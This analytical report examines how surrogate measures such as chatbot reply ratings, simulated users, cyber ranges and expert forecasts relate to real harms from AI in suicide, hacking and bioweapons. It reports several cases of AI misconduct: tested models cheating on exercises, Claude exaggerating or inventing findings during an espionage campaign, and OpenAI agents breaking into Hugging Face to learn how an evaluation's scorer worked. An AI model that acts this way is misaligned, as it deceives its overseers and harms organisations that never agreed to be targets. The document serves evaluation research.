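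To interpret a trial, investigators need to know how much a change in suicidal thoughts affects the number of deaths. A chatbot might double the number of people with suicidal thoughts without changing the risk of death within either group, those with such thoughts and those without. Deaths in the table would then rise from 100 to about 119. The trial would report a risk ratio of 2 for the surrogate, but the ratio for deaths would be about 1.19. The increase in deaths would be smaller if the new thoughts were milder than the existing ones, and larger if the chatbot also encouraged people to act on them.

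Better measurement might strengthen the link between suicidal thoughts and suicide. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within days, but most of the studies measured them only once, often years before a death. Suicide plans predicted death better than unspecified thoughts did, with an odds ratio of 8.5, though only four studies contributed to this figure. An AI trial that measured plans every week might therefore have a better surrogate than one that measured thoughts once, but it would record fewer events.

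### Experts who rate the replies

Many AI studies of self-harm measure what a chatbot writes instead of what a person thinks. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The researchers asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the most dangerous category, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who rates the answers.

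*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tests whether a language model can rate chatbot conversations in place of clinicians. A model simulated users with ten profiles that varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how openly the user disclosed it. Six clinicians, all employed by the mental health care company Spring Health, rated 90 of the resulting conversations, and a language model scored them with the same questions. Agreement between the model and the clinicians would show that the scoring can be automated, but not that highly rated replies keep people safer, because no person at risk read them.

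Research on human crisis lines suggests a way to test whether the qualities experts value in a reply help the person in crisis. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened to 1,431 crisis calls to American helplines and compared how the helpers behaved with how the callers seemed by the end. Callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect and worked through problems with them, but active listening, a standard part of helpers' training, made no significant difference. Some qualities that experts value may therefore have little effect on the caller. Researchers could make the same comparison with chatbot users who had agreed to take part, though how someone feels at the end of a conversation is itself a surrogate outcome.

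### Simulated users

A conversation can go wrong gradually, so newer tests simulate whole conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a test with 30 simulated users, each with a psychological vulnerability and something they want from the chatbot. The investigators ran three conversations between each user and each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, and produced more than 90,000 ratings of individual turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages and rated the individual replies, while a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored whole conversations. If both models are wrong in the same way about how distressed people talk, the simulated users will be unrealistic and the ratings will not reveal it.

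*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, applies a similar method to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Over 20 turns, a model judges whether the chatbot recognised the danger. It also checks for nine harmful behaviours, such as discouraging contact with other people, and seven protective ones, such as suggesting professional help. After every message, the model rates the user's risk on a five-level scale from none to suicidal action.

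Whether a simulated user gets worse after talking to a chatbot is a surrogate outcome, because a language model plays the user. The simulated user's condition depends on the model's instructions and on how the model predicts a person in crisis would react. The test can reliably show that a chatbot missed an explicit warning, but not how many real people would have deteriorated after reading the reply, or whether the warmth that reassures one person would keep another from calling a friend.

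Unlike trials with people, simulations let investigators test the most dangerous situations without putting anyone in danger. Investigators can also repeat the same opening with every new model. Simulations are therefore useful for finding failures and checking whether a company has fixed them, but a 50% drop in a simulation score is not evidence that deaths have fallen by the same amount.

### Trials with people who use chatbots

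In trials with real users, the usual outcomes are loneliness and emotional dependence. The best known of these trials is a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

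On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season might have caused either change. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The link with loneliness was also small, at 0.03 points on a four-point scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use. The registered research questions, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about types of voice and conversation, not the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

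The randomised comparisons are more informative, but their surrogate outcomes are still hard to interpret. Compared with freely chosen conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) and slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 points on a five-point scale). If loneliness and dependence both raise the risk of self-harm, the first effect would increase that risk and the second would reduce it. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for minutes of use, which can distort the comparison between voice and text because the assigned format itself affected use (4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice).

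The stated entry rules required only that participants be adults and fluent in English, so the trial did not explicitly exclude people at risk. But the final sample probably included few of them. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and the rules removed anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, as someone in crisis might. At an annual suicide rate of one in 10,000, there would be about one suicide for every 130 trials of this size and length.

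Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial with a better comparison. They altered a model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased distress at the end of conversations by 6.0 points and the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points. Over the month, participants found the warm versions less engaging but became more attached to them. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

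Because the investigators controlled how warm the model was, the rise in attachment is good evidence that warmth increases attachment. The implications for self-harm are much less clear. An attached user might be badly hurt when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, or might stay alive because of the relationship, and researchers cannot tell which from attachment scores.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared talking daily to Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks against playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial of 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and participants were more likely to form a habit of playing the games than of using the chatbot. With about 90 people per arm, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard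 deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It could also have missed a severe effect on one or two people.

Observational studies can include people whom trials miss. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of people who used AI companions with those of similar people. The companion users began to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The matching cannot account for events that people never posted about, so some users may have turned to a companion because their lives were already getting worse. They may also simply have become more willing to write about their feelings, as patients in the antidepressant trials may have become more willing to talk.

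### What companies and courts have disclosed

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Because such conversations are rare, even a low rate of false positives could greatly inflate the estimate. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Even an exact count would not show whether ChatGPT had caused the distress, relieved it or had no effect on it.

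Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI, a platform for role-play with chatbot characters, and its partner Google settled two suits over the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old. The companies did not admit liability, and because the suits were settled, no court ruled on what caused the deaths. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a suit by a mother who claims that ChatGPT romanticised death and encouraged her 40-year-old son to die. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the filings and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

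On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had no history of mental illness and that three months of conversations led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism. They say he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

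Such cases can reveal failures that the tests should look for. A 20-turn simulation, for example, would probably not reproduce a conversation that changed over three months. A test that averaged the ratings of a chatbot's replies could also give a good score to a conversation with a few disastrous ones. In another suit, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, while his family alleges that it also encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

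The cases alone cannot show how many deaths AI causes. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at a rate of one in 10,000 a year, about 80,000 would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their distress with it shortly beforehand. A real effect could also go unnoticed. A 5% increase would mean 4,000 extra deaths a year, but they would be spread over many countries, and most would never reach a court or a newspaper.

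Lawsuits also leave out the people whom a chatbot may have helped. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 30 credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. These reports are no better than lawsuits as proof of cause, since some of the students would have recovered anyway. The lawsuits are filed after a death and only survivors can answer a survey, so neither source can show the net effect of chatbots on harm.

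A trial published in 2003 compared two drugs for preventing suicide in 980 patients with schizophrenia who were at high risk of suicide. Each patient was given one of the drugs for two years. Patients on clozapine made fewer suicide attempts and needed fewer hospital admissions to prevent an attempt. Five of them died by suicide, compared with three in the other group, but these were far too few deaths to show which drug saved more lives.

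A company with hundreds of millions of users could test whether a promising safeguard prevents suicides by introducing it to a randomly chosen group first. A trial of all users would need millions of people per arm, so enrolling only those who mention suicide to the chatbot would be more practical. The investigators would need consent and access to death records, and users could switch to another chatbot during the trial. If the investigators also recorded suicidal thoughts and rated the chatbot's replies, they could begin to test whether those surrogates predict deaths.

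## Cyber exercises compared with real intrusions

Hacking is the easiest of these harms to rehearse, because attacking a machine is legal if its owner consents. The substitute task can therefore be almost the same as the dangerous one. Real intrusions are also common, so researchers can compare the exercises with them. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to the target outcome when they spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. They found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

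### Trials with human attackers

Many cyber exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of 62 employee volunteers at Meta, which develops the Llama models. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on one challenge without AI, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

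With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge, with or without the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice in the first hour could have inflated its apparent effect. Some volunteers may also have felt rushed in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, which could have hidden a benefit. Having half the volunteers start with the model could have separated its effect from the effect of order.

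AISI later commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level attempted three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

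Almost nobody in either arm finished the harder chains. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If half the participants were novices and a fifth of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain, the trial had only about a 43% chance of detecting an 18-point gain.

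Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped with every step. If so, a trial that stopped after the early steps would have overestimated AI's effect on the whole attack. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. AI may also have changed who finished, so finishers with and without AI may not be comparable despite random assignment. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the results apply to models with their safeguards on.

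*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a significant effect. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). But when Che and colleagues estimated the effect on each task separately and combined the estimates, a participant with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it, and the interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean no effect. The weakest performers seemed to gain most. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once through bad luck tend to do better next time with or without help.

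Data from a hacking competition suggest that AI helps skilled people more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that Hack The Box, which ran the competition, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and that experienced teams did better with AI while less-skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in many ways.

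RAND's null result soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a Claude model run programs itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. One model used progress that another had made on the same target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

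Agents also change what a human trial measures. A participant with a chatbot has to ask good questions and carry out the advice, so the result depends on both the person and the model. If an agent does all the work, the success rate in the AI arm will be close to the agent's success rate when it runs alone, as long as participants can install it and get it to attempt the task.

### Models that attack a network alone

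A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, but an intruder has to link many steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

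AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

| Exercise | Model | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
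| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model completes The Last Ones. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at it, their completion counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

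These runs test a model alone, with no human participants or control group, so they do not measure uplift to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues treat benchmark results as surrogates for uplift that developers can use as an early warning alongside trials with people. The uplift implied by a successful run depends on who uses the model. If a novice who could never have broken in alone can start the model and leave it to finish, almost all of its success is uplift. An expert who would have broken in anyway may only save time.

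The exercise is also easier than most real attacks. AISI designed the network to have a route to success, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. If defenders had even a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes some internal defences, found that agents behaved noisily and were poor at gathering information and linking steps together.

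Models sometimes break the rules of an exercise, which can make them look more capable than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI caught all five models it tested doing this, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can break into the system. But real attackers don't follow rules either, so a model that attacks a system outside the exercise may show a dangerous ability that its score wasn't meant to measure.

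AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planned attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Models can therefore now defeat more than just weakly protected networks, at least in simulation.

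Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The exercise could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the exercise could understate the danger to companies with weaker defences.

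### Intrusions into real organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using Claude to try to break into about 30 real organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

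Anthropic detected this campaign about seven months before AISI reported that any model had completed The Last Ones, so anyone who waited for a model to finish that exercise alone would have been warned too late. A model that gets stuck alone can still help a skilled team that knows how to get it past the difficult points. RAND's trial began in the same month and found little significant uplift, but the two results do not conflict, because the trial's participants were much less skilled than a professional espionage group.

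The campaign also suggests a kind of help that the trials were not designed to measure:

successful intrusions = attackers × targets per attacker × success rate per target

Trials estimate AI's effect on the success rate. If Claude replaced 80% to 90% of the work that the group's staff would otherwise have done, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many organisations, even if no single attack became more likely to succeed. That multiple is probably too high, because Claude may have done a lot of work that a human team would have skipped.

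*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, although this is central to an exercise like The Last Ones. Attackers may not have needed help with this, or the models available at the time may not have been good enough at it.

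The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their scores measure how concerning a case is, including how much the model contributed, and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Researchers therefore cannot use them as the target outcome when checking an exercise.

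In 2026, OpenAI's models also attacked a real organisation during testing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that the models had targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solution to a benchmark. METR investigated and confirmed in August that the agents had broken in, but concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but they were exchanging messages, so this counts as one event, not 700 independent successes. Also in August, AISI disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests, after a comparison of two cyber ranges that covered seven models and 122 runs.

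The intrusion into Hugging Face is good evidence that the abilities these exercises measure can work against a real organisation that had not agreed to be a target. But no human attacker was involved, so it provides no estimate of how much the models would have helped one.

### Why incidents do not give a success rate

To check an exercise against real intrusions, researchers need to know how often attackers succeed with AI and how often similar attackers succeed without it. A handful of successes among 30 targets is weak evidence of the first rate, because it comes from one group that Anthropic happened to catch, and the company can see only how the group used Claude. Nobody knows what the group would have achieved without AI. With its resources, it might have broken into the same organisations by using more people or taking longer.

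Uneven detection can also make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use AI, 1,000 similar attackers do not, and 5% of each group succeed. Investigators learn of half the successful intrusions with AI, because the AI company keeps records, but only a tenth of the others. They will know of 25 intrusions with AI and 5 without it, so AI will appear to have made attackers five times as successful. The bias can also run the other way, for example when attackers run a model on their own computers and leave no records with an AI company.

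Failed attempts are even harder to count, since victims may not notice them and attackers have no reason to report them. Guru and colleagues also studied only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, so their sample probably overrepresents heavy Claude users. Even perfect records of one campaign would provide only a single comparison. Validation across trials requires estimates of AI's effect in both the exercise and real attacks, for many models or settings.

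Authorised penetration tests could provide much better evidence than cyber exercises. Companies already pay security firms to attack their live networks, often without warning the staff defending them. Researchers could randomly assign these tests to teams with or without AI, then compare how often the teams reached an agreed goal. If 30% of teams succeeded without AI and 50% with it, a trial with about 90 organisations per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI says it will track how AI-enabled penetration testing performs on real systems, although it has not announced a randomised trial. The testers would still be professionals with no fear of arrest, but they would face real defenders. The same teams could also attempt the exercise The Last Ones, to let researchers compare AI's effect there with its effect on live networks.

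## Expert forecasts that link trial results to real harm

Researchers can compare cyber exercises with real intrusions, but they have no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so they have asked people to estimate how much a laboratory result should change the expected risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the most direct attempt, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute recruited 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Participants predicted the result of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted the laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, and estimated the risk of a large outbreak.

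### Predictions of the trial

The forecasters estimated what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet arm | AI arm | AI arm ÷ internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, and they may have underestimated how hard their daily work is for a beginner. But they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, so their forecast of the risk ratio was the closest. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

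The trial contradicts the predicted success rates more clearly than the predicted uplift. So few people in the AI arm finished that their true success rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. But the confidence interval for the risk ratio includes all three forecast ratios in the table.

### From laboratory success to an outbreak

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

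Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would conclude from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. In each scenario, the investigators specified how many people succeeded. The last column of the table shows the elasticity, which measures how fast risk rises relative to the surrogate:

elasticity = ln(risk ÷ risk in first row) ÷ ln(success rate ÷ success rate in first row)

| Success in the AI arm | Median outbreak risk | Increase in success | Increase in risk | Elasticity |
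|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | | | |
| 25% | 0.7% | 5 times | 2.3 times | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 10 times | 4.3 times | 0.64 |

An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the success rate doubles the risk. At 0.5, the success rate has to quadruple for the risk to double. These figures are approximate, because rounding in the published medians alone could put the first elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7.

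These forecasts are the closest thing to a curve linking a surrogate to harm for biological uplift. Medical researchers can draw such a curve from past trials, but nobody has data on the harm from biological attacks, so the forecasters estimated it. They considered the tasks used in the trial and a specific harm in a specific year.

### Why the risk rises slowly

Barriers after the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and spreading the virus, help explain why the risk is low, but they don't necessarily make it rise slowly as more people become able to make a virus. If they stopped nine out of ten attackers, doubling the number of people who could make a virus would still double the number of attacks. A low elasticity therefore doesn't by itself show that forecasters expect strong barriers.

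The medians show no sign that later barriers stop a larger share of the extra people, which could explain an elasticity below 1. Someone who can make a virus only with AI's help may also be worse at obtaining materials or keeping a secret, but then each further gain in laboratory success should add less risk than the one before. Going from 5% to 25% success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk for each point of success, and going from 25% to 50% adds 0.024.

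The medians fit a simpler explanation better, in which some of the risk has nothing to do with novices:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate in the AI arm

This gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2% for the three scenarios. About two thirds of the risk in the first scenario would come from other sources, such as governments, trained biologists and laboratory accidents. Such a fixed component is expected because the outbreak question counted accidents as well as attacks. If the question had covered only deliberate attacks by novices, the elasticity might have been close to 1.

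The forecasters' other answers also suggest that they saw a weaker link between laboratory ability and outbreaks than between the trial's tasks and laboratory ability. Most thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus over several months. When they learned the trial's result, they lowered their estimates of that ability much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

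*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that forecasters think some barriers could be strengthened. According to the institute's summary, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Jailbreak protection reduces AI's help, so only part of this fall reflects a barrier outside the laboratory.

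### Why the curve is still opinion

The people who drew the curve had just misjudged an eight-week trial with a defined set of tasks, and an outbreak years later is harder to predict. Accuracy on the trial also did little to settle how likely an outbreak is. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, none of whom was a virologist. After learning the result, these 15 gave a median outbreak risk of 0.10%, compared with 0.2% for everyone who answered again.

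The forecasters' answers also became more alike in the second survey. This is only weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

The forecasters revised their risk estimates by less than the curve implies. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI arm to succeed, and only 5.2% did. A fall of that size more than halves the risk on the curve, but the median risk estimate fell by only a third. Some of the difference is reasonable, since the trial tested models from 2025 and the outbreak question was about 2028.

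The earlier survey provides another check on whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. Its experts put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The later survey began after that, yet its median risk estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys used different groups and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some forecasters may not have known about o3's score. Even so, people's forecasts about a hypothetical result may be a poor guide to what they will believe once it happens.

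Conditional forecasts also don't distinguish causation from correlation, a known flaw that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. A forecaster who hears that 25% of novices succeeded may infer that AI has also become more useful to experts, and raise their risk estimate for both reasons. This is acceptable for predicting harm from a trial result. But a company that used the curve to estimate the benefit of blocking laboratory advice to novices would probably overestimate that benefit, because the AI's other abilities would remain.

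Events are unlikely to settle the matter. Even if the true risk were 1.3% a year, there would most likely be no outbreak in 2028. Rejecting that figure at the usual 5% significance level would take about 230 years with no outbreak.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Instead of asking for a single overall judgement, an analyst can estimate the chance of passing each stage of an attack and multiply the results. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this method to individuals and groups of up to five who engineer a virus. He calculates:

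expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Operational success covers obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti makes separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

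He then supposes that AI increases the share of science graduates who can make influenza in a three-month trial from 1% to 11%, and also helps them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. He estimates that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The laboratory result accounts for only part of this sevenfold increase. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the biologists' success rate, that it helps people without degrees, and that more non-biologists would try once they knew AI could help. Multiplying his central estimates gives a baseline risk of about 0.16%. Changing only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 11%, raises the risk to about 0.47%.

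The surrogate has therefore risen elevenfold and the risk has nearly tripled, an elasticity of about 0.45, which is close to the forecasters' figure. The risk rises less than the surrogate because, in the model, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, and teaching science graduates to make a virus leaves that part unchanged. Righetti co-wrote the earlier forecasting survey and used its answers to set some of his numbers, so the agreement is not independent support for either estimate.

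Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the exact overall probability if each one applies to people who have passed all the previous stages. Righetti tries to account for this by raising his estimate of operational success, since anyone able to make a virus is probably more capable or persistent than average. Multiplying success rates for the general population would understate the risk.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that forecasts can also understate an attacker's chance of success by considering only one route past a stage. An attacker who can try several routes is more likely to get through than one who relies on any single route. With three independent routes that each work 20% of the time, an attacker who can try all three has a 49% chance.

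Small errors also compound when a task has many steps. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a method that divides a model's instructions into steps, predicts each step's chance of success by comparing its text with similar examples, and multiplies the predictions. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the whole protocol works 35% of the time, but at 80% per step it works only 11% of the time. A modest error in judging the text can therefore change the final score about threefold, apart from any uncertainty about whether anyone wants to carry out an attack.

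### The factor that no laboratory trial measures

In Righetti's model, the greatest uncertainty is about how many people would try. The table gives his estimates for biologists with doctorates, the largest source of baseline risk. The last column shows each factor's share of the uncertainty about the annual chance of an epidemic, measured as variance in the logarithm of that chance. The calculation assumes that the factors vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

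| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | 15% |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 5% to 50% | 10 | 15% |
| Operational success | 65% | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 2% |
| People who try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 to 3 per million | 100 | 61% |
| Virus causes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 | 6% |

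If the share of people who try were ten times lower in all three groups, the baseline risk would be about 0.016% a year. If the share were ten times higher, the risk would be about 1.6%, more than Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario. Uncertainty about how many people try therefore covers a much wider range on its own than the sevenfold effect he attributes to AI.

Righetti had little direct evidence for this factor. He judged that about two terrorists with science degrees in the past 30 years might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could have, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Known plots to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate ten times higher. He chose 0.03 attempts per million a year for science graduates and assumed that biologists with doctorates were ten times as likely to try, partly because they would know the option existed.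 Public records may also miss most attempts. For ricin, a poison involved in several American cases, some experts told him the true number of people with such intentions was more than 30 times the official figure.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. The experts' median risk estimate rose from 0.2% to 0.6% in the AI scenario, a smaller increase than Righetti's. All the reviewers had read his reasoning first, which probably moved their estimates closer to his. Even so, for several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

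A better laboratory trial would reduce this uncertainty only slightly. Based on the ranges in the table, the 90% interval for the risk from biologists with doctorates spans a factor of about 360. Even if a trial established their laboratory success rate exactly, the interval would span a factor of about 220. Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to private information may be better able to narrow the estimate of how many people would try.

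## Whether a surrogate checked on one generation of models holds for the next

Companies have released successors to every model that participants used in the virus trial. A new model can change the uplift, which trials are meant to measure. If it helps more people finish a laboratory task, the surrogate rises and investigators can see the change. A new model can also change how the surrogate relates to the harm, and only this undermines the surrogate, because the same laboratory result then goes with more or fewer attacks than before.

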